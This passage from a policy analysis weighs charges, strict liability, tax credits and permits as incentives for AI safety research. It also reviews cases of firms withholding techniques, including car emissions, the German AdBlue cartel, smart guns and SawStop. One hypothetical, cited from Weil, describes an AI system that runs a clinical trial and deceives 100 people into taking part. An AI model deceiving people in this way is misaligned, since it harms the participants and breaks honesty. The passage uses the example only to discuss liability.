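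DuPont did not keep all of the expected advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe report that electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Customers or rivals of an AI developer that pushes for a stricter duty could likewise meet that duty without the developer's technique.

### Rivals, outsiders and an up-to-date floor

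For the clauses to advance safety techniques, AI companies would have to compete on those techniques. Companies competing to build the most capable model could all neglect watermarks. Their compliance costs would also have to differ, since a company gains little from a stricter duty that costs everyone the same. If the leading companies are too similar to gain an advantage this way, the pressure to improve the techniques has to come from outside inventors, who need funding and, for some techniques, access to the models.

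An authority that wants companies to compete on safety also has to recognise a better technique and raise the floor before the inventor loses its lead. Suppose rivals need two years to copy a new technique and a standards committee needs three years to require it. By the time the duty tightens, both companies in the worked example have a cost of 12, and the innovator has paid for research that leaves it with a lower profit than before.

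## The case for charges, strict liability and research funding instead

If companies had to pay for the harm their products cause, a company that developed a safer technique would save money as soon as the technique reduced harm, without waiting for a standards committee to require it. Supporters of this third approach accept that technique-based duties spread existing methods. But they argue that companies invest in research to reduce what they pay for the harm that remains after they comply, and under a feasibility limit or a state-of-the-art floor they pay nothing for that harm.

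### A charge on every unit of harm

The argument for charges comes from the economics of pollution. If a factory pays a charge on every tonne it emits, each tonne it avoids saves money, however clean the factory already is. *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002) reviews models of how companies respond to charges and regulation. Downing and White (1986) and Milliman and Prince (1989) both found that charges give companies more reason to adopt a new technique than direct regulation does.

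Suppose people alter 100 million images a year from the watermark company in the critics' example. The current watermark disappears from 40 million of them, and the better one would disappear from 10 million. The government charges €0.30 for each lost mark.

| Watermark | Running cost per year | Charge per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (survives 60% of edits) | €4 million | €12 million | €16 million |
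| Better (survives 90% of edits) | €10 million | €3 million | €13 million |

The better watermark saves €3 million a year, so the €5 million research project pays for itself in 20 months. Under a feasibility limit, the same project cost the company €35 million over five years. The company also has an incentive to improve beyond 90%, because a watermark that survived 95% of edits would save another €1.5 million a year in charges. Under a fixed 90% target, it would gain nothing from that improvement.

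A charge also avoids much of the ratchet effect. Milliman and Prince asked whether companies would oppose the change that an authority ought to make after a technique improves. If the authority uses a standard, it should tighten it, which gives companies a reason to resist. Under a charge, it should usually lower the rate, which companies would welcome, because each remaining tonne of pollution tends to do less harm when the total is lower.

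Later models made the ranking less certain. Jaffe and colleagues report that Fischer and colleagues (1998) found no instrument that was always best for innovation. The best one depended on how easily rivals could copy a technique, what the research cost, how harm rose with pollution and how many companies polluted. A higher charge can also reduce a company's sales, leaving it less output over which to recover its research costs.

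Little direct evidence exists on invention in pollution control, apart from work on power-plant scrubbers, so Jaffe and colleagues rely largely on studies of energy efficiency. Newell and colleagues (1999) studied home appliances sold in the US between 1958 and 1993. When energy prices rose, manufacturers introduced more efficient models and dropped old ones, whereas efficiency standards worked largely by removing inefficient models. If energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level, air conditioners and gas water heaters would have been about a quarter to a half less efficient in 1993. This supports the claim that standards spread existing techniques while prices encourage new ones. But prices do not always have the stronger effect. Greene (1990) found that fuel economy standards had about twice as much effect as fuel prices on the cars of the three big American manufacturers.

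### Harm that is hard to price

In the watermark example, a company recovers the cost of the research within five years only if the charge is above about €0.23 per lost mark. Nobody knows whether the harm is that large. Losing the mark on a holiday picture probably harms no one, but losing it on a fake photograph of a bank run could do a great deal of damage. Counting each company's lost marks is also difficult, because an authority that finds an unmarked image often cannot tell whose system generated it. The authority could instead base the charge on the failure rate in a test, but companies would argue about which edits to include.

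The law professor Gabriel Weil sees a similar problem with taxing the risk of an AI catastrophe. A government can tax carbon dioxide because each tonne adds a roughly known amount to climate damage. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) points out that it is much harder to say how much a particular decision by an AI company adds to the risk. He prefers liability because a court can look at a specific failure after it happens and can often trace the harm to a specific system.

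### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Weil argues that reasonable care for AI developers would mean only "well-established safety practices". Under negligence, a developer that had adopted all of them would pay nothing for the remaining harm, so it would save nothing by discovering a new precaution. Strict liability would make it pay for that harm, so discovering a precaution that reduced the harm would save it money.

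Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, give a simple model of this incentive. A company uses an old technology O and could develop a new one, N. Each technology brings an expected profit b and injures someone with probability r, and each injury costs the company H on average in liability. The company chooses its chance of success, x, and pays x²/2 for the research. Its best choice is:

x = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H

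The first bracket is the extra profit from the new technology, and the second is the reduction in injuries. If the total is zero or negative, the company does no research.

The liability rule determines which injuries the company pays for. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that American courts rely so heavily on custom that the rule often works against innovators. In their example, a doctor invents a new way to stabilise accident victims' heads. It injures 2% of patients, while the customary method costs the same and injures 5%. The doctor may have to pay for every failure of the new method, but may defeat every lawsuit by following custom. The table puts these figures into Galasso and Luo's formula, with H = 10 and no difference in profit.

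| Liability rule | Expected liability, customary method | Expected liability, new method | Chosen chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30% |
| Negligence, courts accept both methods as careful | 0 | 0 | No research |
| Negligence, courts accept only the customary method | 0 | 0.2 | No research, even if the new method earned slightly more |

Following custom does not always protect a defendant. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that few others carried. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that a large enough improvement will probably reach the market anyway. They suggest either ending custom's special status or giving innovations the same status. A floor based on accepted good practice could create a similar problem in AI, since a developer that replaces an accepted method with a better but unfamiliar one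 may have to prove that the new method is better.

Strict liability also discourages some useful products. In the same model, a more capable product that adds 0.4 to profit but raises the injury rate by three percentage points has a 10% chance of success under strict liability and a 40% chance under no liability. That is the right result if the extra profit reflects the product's full value to society. But Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that inventors rarely capture the full value of a breakthrough, so liability that is too strong leads to too little innovation.

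### A partial defence of negligence

In *Innovative Negligence Rules*, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013) argue that negligence can reward innovation if courts judge companies mainly by the safety they achieve rather than by how much they spend. Suppose a court expects developers to block 99% of attacks, which costs most of them €10 million a year. A developer with a better technique that does this for €6 million saves €4 million. If the court instead expected every developer to spend €10 million, that developer would save nothing. *Innovative negligence rules* (2014), the published version, adds that the standard of care should be higher or lower than usual depending on whether a new technology reduces or increases expected harm.

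This would reward cheaper ways of blocking 99% of attacks, but a developer would still gain nothing by blocking 99.9%. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni recommend strict liability when the party that causes the harm has the technology to reduce it, and negligence when the victim has it. AI developers control most techniques for making models robust, so this suggests strict liability for them. Negligence may be better where a business customer can prevent its own losses, for example by limiting what an AI agent can do on its network.

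*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule that combines negligence and strict liability. Careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer pays for accidents in which neither was careless. In the paper's model, this gives the manufacturer the right incentive to research safer robots. *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law* (Jacob, 2015) finds that strict liability does better than negligence, especially when research mainly reduces risk rather than the cost of precautions.

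A fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. When many people are harmed at once, strict liability concentrates the losses on one company, while negligence leaves them spread across the victims. Franzoni (2016), in *Correlated accidents*, found that this favours negligence if the parties dislike risk.

### The EU defence for undiscoverable defects

EU law already makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. But the Product Liability Directive of 1985 includes a *development-risk defence*, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product entered circulation. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU Court of Justice held that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's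 usual practice. The court's Advocate General gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not reasonably know about.

This standard is higher than the AI Act's "generally acknowledged state of the art" and closer to the GPAI Code's "forefront of research". The defence is also narrower than a feasibility limit, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have fixed it. A developer that knows attackers can get around its safeguards cannot use the defence just because no fix exists. But the victim still has to show that the product was defective, and a court might decide that people cannot expect a level of safety no developer can deliver.

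Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Article 11 keeps the defence, but the relevant period now includes any time the product is still within the manufacturer's control, for example because the manufacturer can update it. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and researchers publish a new kind of attack in June. If the developer can still update the model, it will struggle to use the defence for an attack of that kind in September. Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence under certain conditions.

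The defence leaves AI companies with some of the incentive to stay ignorant that Wagner described in the chemical industry. If they do little research on how to test models, more defects remain undiscoverable and the companies pay for fewer of them. American law makes a similar allowance, which *Torts v. Technology* (2016) defends on the grounds that it spares innovators "potentially existential liability" for risks that nobody could have known about.

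The new directive also limits individuals' claims to death, injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data files. They cannot claim for a damaged reputation or a distorted election, so the directive gives developers little reason to make watermarks more durable.

### Liability and medical device patents

Research on medical devices gives some evidence of how liability affects innovation. Galasso and Luo studied US states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, which reduced what doctors risked having to pay. Using data from 1985 to 2005, they found that a cap reduced medical device patenting by 15% on average. The fall was largest in fields where patients sued most often, and the caps did not seem to affect the best or the worst patents. Their explanation is that doctors who faced less liability had less reason to buy devices that helped them avoid accidents.

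Their second study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), found the opposite effect. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million. Its revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants not involved in the lawsuits with patents for other medical devices. The two had followed similar trends before 1990, but implant patenting then fell immediately, and the gap widened over the next five years. They call the effect large, but found no significant change in suppliers' own patenting of polymers. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers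 from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

Lawsuits against device makers themselves had a more mixed effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that the companies sued, and others selling the same type of device, introduced fewer new products. But they did not patent less, and the lawsuits appear to have led them to develop safer devices. Galasso and Luo also summarise an older study by Viscusi and Moore (1993) that helps to reconcile these findings. Among large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984, higher liability costs were associated with more research spending, except where those costs were very high.

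Together, the studies suggest that liability encourages safety research when it falls on companies that can make the product safer and is proportionate to what they earn. A university that gives AI companies a free watermark detector would be in a position closer to DuPont's. The evidence is limited because patents do not measure safety and the 15% result concerns the liability of doctors, who only use the devices.

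*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) offers more direct evidence on safety. After the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its approval rules for some established types of device, companies produced more and better new technologies, and severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase. These injuries and malfunctions fell where companies faced greater liability, which suggests that liability can partly replace approval rules.

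### Catastrophes, causation and certification

Liability is a weak incentive if a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A developer worth €50 billion that might cause €1 trillion in damage can lose only €50 billion, or a twentieth of the harm. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. If the court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and each victim would receive another $20 million. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance the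 more dangerous their models could be, so that they start paying for the risk when they deploy a model.

The $20 million is 200 times each victim's actual loss. Weil acknowledges that American courts are reluctant to award such high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, so legislation might be needed. The 0.2% figure would also be very uncertain, although any regulator deciding how strict to be has to make a similar estimate. A bigger weakness is that the method fails if a catastrophe happens without smaller accidents first.

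Victims also have to prove what caused their harm. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, notes that AI harms tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause. Under Directive 2024/2853, a court can presume the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the link is likely. The presumption does not help when the harm passes through many people's decisions. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a company that publishes details of its model, which helps competitors catch up and pushes the leading companies to take less care. No court could sensibly hold the first company liable for an accident at one of the others.

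Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes almost the reverse of Weil's approach. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models, which would give them a strong reason to get certified. Whether they did more research would depend on what the certifiers required, and a certifier that required only current good practice would create another state-of-the-art floor.

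### Paying for the research

Even perfect liability would not produce enough safety research, because a company that finds a better technique cannot easily stop others from using it. Weil calls this a public good problem and suggests prizes and other subsidies. A prize does not guarantee that anyone will use the result, as Whirlpool found with its refrigerator.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for AI safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law subsidised research on rare diseases, and hundreds of treatments won approval in the following decades. Arbel argues that AI companies have enough money but spend too little of it on safety. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but gave it 1% to 2%. A credit could lead a company to assign its next engineers or chips to safety research.

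Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that safety research is hard to separate from general AI development, and would use audits to police the boundary. Arbel also thinks companies would have little reason to divert modest subsidies to making models more capable, since they already spend heavily on that. But a company could claim the credit without diverting anything, for research it would have done anyway. If a company already spends €100 million on qualifying research and a 25% credit persuades it to spend €120 million, the government pays €30 million for €20 million of extra research.

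Arbel also suggests giving customers a tax reduction of, say, 10% on AI services that pass a strict safety certification, and companies with a good safety record could get priority in government contracts. Jaffe and colleagues report some support for subsidising buyers. In American house building, a cut in the cost of insulation increased its use about three times as much as an equal percentage rise in energy prices. But they warn that such subsidies are expensive for the public because they also go to people who would have bought the product anyway.

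Permits would raise money for the government instead of costing it. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a cap on the computing power used for high-stakes training runs, with permits that companies can trade. A company with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits. For instance, if a training run normally required 100 permits, a company with good safeguards might need 80 and one with poor safeguards 150. The company with good safeguards could sell the permits it saved, and the government could spend the revenue from auctioning permits on independent testing.

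Computing power is easier to measure than harm, but Christoph accepts that the two are not the same and that developers might split up training runs to stay below the threshold. The incentive to improve safety would come entirely from the discount, which depends on independent evaluations. If those evaluations are poor, a company could earn the discount with safeguards that pass tests but fail in use.

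## Do firms hold back techniques when duties follow availability?

Critics of feasibility limits predict that companies will hold back a technique if its availability would make their duties stricter, while defenders predict that someone else will supply it. Five disputes over cars, handguns and table saws bear on these predictions, but only two involve a law that imposed a duty as soon as a technique became available. The evidence ranges from a cartel that its members admitted to allegations that no court has confirmed.

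### California's two-device rule

California's vehicle law of 1960 set up a board to test devices that reduced pollution from cars. Kennedy and Weekes, in *Control of Automobile Emissions*, explain that a type of device became compulsory only after the board had certified two devices of that type. The state's attorney general thought this rule was meant to encourage research, since 44 devices were in development when the legislature considered the law. Opponents of the rule replied that if the state had waited for a second polio vaccine before using the first, many more children would have been crippled.

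The rule gave carmakers a reason to hold back, because they did not have to control exhaust fumes until the board had certified two devices. But anyone could apply for certification, and four pairs of outside companies did so in 1961. Three pairs offered catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas through a chemical reaction, and the fourth offered a device that burned the fumes. The board approved all four devices on 17 June 1964.

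General Motors et al.'s *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971) reprints the board's records of how the carmakers responded. Eight weeks after the approvals, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board they would meet the exhaust limits on most of their 1966 models. Ford applied for approval of its own system in September 1964, and General Motors and American Motors followed in October. All three systems pumped air into the exhaust ports and had to meet the same limits as the outsiders' devices. The board approved them in July 1965.

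The timing suggests that the outsiders forced the carmakers to act, but it does not show that the carmakers had been hiding finished systems. They may have done much of the work only when the duty became certain. The accusation fits Chrysler least well, because it had applied for approval of a package of mainly carburettor and ignition changes in July 1963, eleven months before the board approved the outsiders' devices.

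The outsiders gained little from triggering the duty. In 1965 the legislature ruled out compulsory servicing of exhaust controls, and the board doubted that the outsiders' devices would still meet the limits after a year without servicing. In September the board suspended their approval for new cars unless the state made servicing compulsory. The restrictions applied to devices approved before 13 July 1965, so they did not affect the General Motors, Ford and American Motors systems, which the board had approved on 14 July, although their makers also recommended annual maintenance.

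The carmakers selected these records for their defence in a later lawsuit, so the selection may favour them. But the doubts about the outsiders' devices predated the lawsuit. When the board's staff recommended the device that burned off fumes, they noted a lack of adequate data on its performance beyond 12,000 miles. The state also set a price limit of $65 for devices fitted to used cars, and a Los Angeles pollution official told legislators in 1966 that the approved device cost about $85 to $90. The carmakers could have had good engineering and commercial reasons to prefer their own systems.

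The same official said the head of Norris Thermador, one of the outside companies, wanted some assurance about the legislature's plans before investing millions of dollars in production. A supplier has less reason to develop the next device if it can lose its market through a change in the law.

### The American antitrust suit

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four carmakers and their trade association. According to the history site The Pop History Dig, it alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The complaint covered the research, manufacture and installation of controls, and the purchase of patents from other companies. Time's *Autos* reported allegations that the carmakers had installed controls only because outside companies had developed similar devices, and that they had used a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they would pay for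 outsiders' patents.

If the allegations were true, the carmakers did what Yao's model predicts when an industry makes research decisions jointly. Sharing patents would also have weakened the incentive to raise rivals' costs, as leaked technology did in Puller's simulations.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the opinion in which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement, records that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without charging anyone. The carmakers denied wrongdoing and refused any settlement that included an admission of liability. Los Angeles County, New York and others wanted a trial or an admission because either would have helped them claim damages. The court refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) upheld its judgment.

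The settlement, as restated in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), nevertheless banned the companies from conspiring to limit the development of pollution controls or agreeing to delay their installation. They also had to give anyone who asked a royalty-free license to the patents they had shared before the settlement. This made existing techniques available to others without taking away the reward for later inventions.

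The settlement didn't require any carmaker to do more research. It is hard to tell whether research increased as a result, because the 1970 Clean Air Act set much stricter targets soon afterwards.

### The German diesel agreement

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Injecting more can clean the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. In June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small tanks that would last 10,000 km. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), a summary of its decision against them, gives the resulting tank size for most carmakers as 8 to 10 litres, assuming a car used 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km. At 2 litres per 1,000 km, a 10-litre tank would have been empty after 5,000 km.

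The companies knew that, in some real driving conditions, more AdBlue could clean the exhaust better than the law required. They signalled to each other that they would not try to do this, and they exchanged information on tank sizes, ranges and expected consumption until October 2014.

The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. All three admitted taking part and settled, so the evidence of an agreement is much stronger here than in the American case.

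EU competition law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development. The Commission treated this agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning that it was illegal by nature, whatever its effects. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, a legal analysis, points out that the Commission therefore did not have to show that the companies had carried it out. The companies never introduced a uniform tank, and their tanks stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed. The Commission had never before fined a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. BMW still objected that the Commission had calculated the fine much as it would for a price-fixing cartel.

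The Commission did not determine whether the cars met the emission limits or did better, according to its press release, reprinted as EACCNY's *Antitrust*. It also dropped a similar charge about particle filters for petrol cars because it had too little evidence.

The case is weaker evidence for the ratchet effect than it first appears, because legislators had fixed the emission limits in advance and a cleaner car would not have made the duty stricter automatically. The companies may have wanted to hide from legislators what the technique could do, but the Commission's summary contains no such finding. They could also have wanted to avoid the cost of competing on something few buyers notice. According to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*, the companies said the smaller tanks were meant to make refilling convenient for customers. The Commission accepted that small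 tanks saved weight and space, which reduced fuel use. These benefits could explain why each company wanted a small tank, but not why the companies promised each other not to clean exhaust better than the law required.

### New Jersey's smart-gun law

A "smart gun" is a handgun that only an authorised person can fire, for example someone wearing a matching watch. New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 would have required nearly all new handguns sold in the state to be smart guns, starting three years after the first suitable model became available. Delivery of a single model to a dealer anywhere in the United States was enough to start the process.

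The German company Armatix tried to sell its iP1 pistol in 2014. Gun owners objected that one sale in another state could lead to a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey. A Maryland dealer who had planned to stock the pistol dropped it after receiving death threats, and a California shop distanced itself from it after similar protests. Later that year, New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, because anyone could fire it when the watch that unlocked it was close enough.

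The duty never took effect. In 2019 New Jersey replaced it with a law that requires dealers to stock at least one smart gun after a state commission has approved a model. Customers may still buy an ordinary gun. Loretta Weinberg, a sponsor of the original law, supported the change because she had come to see the old rule as an obstacle to the technology.

This is the clearest case of an availability trigger discouraging the sale of a technique, but the pressure came from customers and campaigners. Armatix wanted to sell its pistol but could not find dealers. The trigger was only one of the pistol's problems. The iP1 fired small-calibre ammunition and cost about $1,800 with its watch, far more than an ordinary pistol of that kind, and many gun owners doubted that the electronics would work in an emergency. Gun owners were also hostile to smart guns before the law passed. In 2000 they boycotted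 Smith & Wesson after it signed an agreement with the federal government that included a promise to develop them.

### The SawStop allegations

SawStop's table saw runs a small electrical signal through the blade. When the blade touches skin, the signal changes and a brake stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. Its inventors offered the technique to the big saw makers in the early 2000s but could not agree on a licence, so they founded a company and began selling their own saws in 2004.

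SawStop sued the saw makers in 2014, alleging that they had agreed at a 2001 trade association meeting not to license its blade brake, because they feared lawsuits. American courts may treat a product as defective if a feasible design would have made it safer. If one company had adopted the brake, injured customers could have argued that every saw should have one.

In *SD3 v. Black & Decker* (2015), a federal appeals court let the boycott claim proceed against several of the companies, but not the claim that they had manipulated the industry's safety standards. At that stage, the court had to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations were true. The litigation ended without a finding that the companies had conspired.

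The alleged motive was plausible. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), another appeals court upheld $1.5 million in damages for a worker injured by a Ryobi saw without such a brake. But each company could also have had its own reasons to refuse a licence. SawStop wanted a royalty, the brake would have added a lot to the price of a cheap saw, and customers would have had to replace the cartridge, and often the blade, each time the brake fired.

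SawStop's founders also asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2003 to require this kind of protection. They held patents on the technique, so a stricter duty would have brought them customers, which fits the defenders' argument.

### Other explanations and missing cases

No one has proved in any of the five cases that a single company finished a technique and hid it to keep its legal duty low. The German companies admitted that they jointly held back, but they did so under limits that were fixed in advance. The carmakers' behaviour in California fits either deliberate delay or ordinary reluctance to pay for something their customers did not want.

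Cost and weak demand could explain much of that reluctance. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) quotes the engineer Phil Myers, who wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not voluntarily pay extra for emission controls. In January 1969, the month of the antitrust suit, Chrysler's head of emission control said that the industry had done its job and that further reductions would cost the country $10 billion. He had an interest in giving a high estimate, but a company that believed it would have had little reason to do more research under any rule that let it wait.

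Low research spending is ambiguous for the same reason. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reports that Chrysler was later suspected of stalling because it spent only 10% to 16% as much on emission research as General Motors or Ford. But Chrysler was smaller and had less money to invest.

Successful withholding probably happens more often than these cases suggest, because it leaves little evidence. A company that cancels a project early has no finished technique for anyone to discover. If a company finishes a technique but withholds it, outsiders may learn of it only through a leak, as with AI text watermarks that developers built but did not release. The Commission learned of the German agreement from one of the participating companies, but a company that acts alone has no partner to report it. Courts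 also publish less when cases settle. In the American suit, the grand jury's evidence stayed with the Justice Department, and people claiming damages had to show good cause to get it.

The missing cases do not all support the critics, since companies also abandon many techniques because they work badly, and those decisions rarely reach a court either. The five cases therefore show only the circumstances in which companies might withhold techniques, not how often they do.

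### What antitrust law can stop

Antitrust law makes it riskier for companies to agree to withhold techniques. A company that joins an agreement has to trust that no other member will report it, and a large fine makes reporting more attractive. But enforcement is slow. The Commission's decision came twelve years after the German companies made their agreement and almost seven years after it ended.

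The law also has to leave room for useful cooperation. In *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the German companies, the European Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue a case over their joint software for dosing AdBlue, because each company configured it for its own cars. The department also accepted a common position on future emission laws, provided that the companies did not use it to coordinate what they sold. Competitors may therefore jointly tell legislators that a stricter duty is not feasible, as long as each remains free to sell a product that meets it.

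American policy moved in the same direction. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the original settlement barred the carmakers from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on emission and safety standards. The 1982 version allowed joint statements and lawful joint research, but barred the companies from agreeing to stop each other from filing their own statements.

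The American and European bans on such agreements do not apply when a company, such as a leading AI developer, decides on its own to stop a project.

### Conditions that recur

| Case | Trigger for a stricter duty | Who controlled the technique | Could outsiders supply it? | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California exhaust devices | Two certified devices | Outside suppliers and carmakers | Yes, but carmakers had to install it on new cars | Controls on most 1966 models; outsiders lost their approvals | Official records; motive unproved |
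| American antitrust suit | California's rule, for part of the period | Carmakers, through shared patents, and outsiders | Yes, with the same limit | Ban on joint delay; free licences for older patents | Settled without admission |
| German diesel cars | None; limits fixed in advance | Carmakers | Not without the carmakers, who chose tank size and dosing | €875 million in fines | Admitted in a settlement |
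| New Jersey smart guns | One suitable model on sale | Specialist makers such as Armatix | Yes, but they needed dealers | Duty never started; replaced in 2019 | Public record; several causes |
| SawStop | Lawsuits over saws without the brake | SawStop | Yes, as a complete saw | SawStop entered the market; most rivals did not license | Conspiracy alleged only |

The outsiders did best when they could reach customers without the regulated companies. SawStop could build a complete saw, while the makers of catalytic converters needed carmakers to fit them at the factory. Armatix had a complete product, but dealers were unwilling to sell it. An outside inventor of a watermark or a safeguard is more like the converter makers, because the AI developer decides what goes into its model.

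Car buyers also had little reason to pay for the benefit, because most of it went to other people. SawStop's customers, by contrast, were protecting their own fingers, and enough of them paid extra to keep the company in business. In both the car and saw disputes, competitors met regularly through trade associations or technical working groups. Such meetings make a joint decision easier, although most of what happens at them is legal.

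The two laws with an availability trigger differed in who could activate it. In California, a public board could certify a device that no carmaker wanted. In New Jersey, a dealer had to agree to take delivery of the gun, so opponents could keep the duty from starting by pressuring dealers. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, as the Commission reads it, resembles the New Jersey law in this respect, since feasibility depends partly on what is on the market. If a public body could test a prototype watermark and declare it feasible, as California's board did with exhaust devices, developers would have less control over when their duty grows.

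## Do demands beyond current techniques produce new ones? Evidence from emissions law

New Jersey's duty to sell smart guns would take effect only after somebody had sold one. In the US Clean Air Act of 1970, by contrast, Congress set the result and the deadline, and carmakers had to find a technique. Earlier federal laws had let officials set only limits that existing technology could meet. In 1967 the secretary responsible complained that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand", according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the main court opinion on the new Act.

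### The 1970 Act and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975-model cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% a year later. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to *Clean Air Act of 1970* by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such warnings. In 1972 Ernest Starkman, a vice-president of General Motors, told Congress that production might conceivably stop altogether.

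The Act contained what one senator called an "escape hatch". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith to meet them and showed that effective technology was not available. The suspension also had to be essential to the public interest or public health, and a National Academy of Sciences study must not have found the technology to be available. Relief was therefore meant to be temporary and was much harder to get than under a feasibility limit.

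Five companies applied in spring 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test cars, but only one had met both limits, and none had been driven for 50,000 miles, the distance the controls had to last. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the applications anyway. He adjusted the companies' data for factors such as leaded fuel, wear and a replacement catalyst, and predicted that they could probably comply in time.

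Four American companies sued, arguing that "available" technology had to exist when a company applied for relief. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because carmakers needed about two years to prepare for production and could keep improving the technique in the meantime. The EPA could therefore predict what engineers would finish, provided it reasoned from known components and reliable data. The court's view of what is available is broader than the European Commission's reading of Article 50(2), under which providers don't have to use solutions that are yet to be developed.

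The companies still won a second hearing. ELR's summary of *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) explains that the court found their evidence that the technology was unavailable stronger than the EPA's prediction. The court also thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would be worse than wrongly granting one. About 28% of American workers outside farming depended on the car industry and its products.

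By then the technique had improved. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints Ruckelshaus's new decision, issued that April. Six General Motors cars with catalytic converters had completed 50,000 miles. Three still met the limits and two came close. Starkman now testified that the company was "on a very steep learning curve". Ruckelshaus thought that models accounting for 66% of sales would almost certainly pass, and that their controls would cost about $160 more per car than those on 1973 models.

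He nevertheless granted the suspension, because the industry had never mass-produced converters and would have needed more than ten million in the first year. The carmakers wanted a delay, which gave him a reason to discount their warnings about production, but two suppliers of catalysts and their components gave similar warnings even though a delay would cost them sales. As a compromise, he set limits for California that required converters on all new passenger cars there, about a tenth of the national market. Elsewhere, most models could meet the interim limits without a converter.

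| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original target | 0.41 (for 1975) | 3.4 (for 1975) | 0.4 (for 1976) |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit in California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Year the original target took effect nationally | 1980 | 1981 | 1994 |

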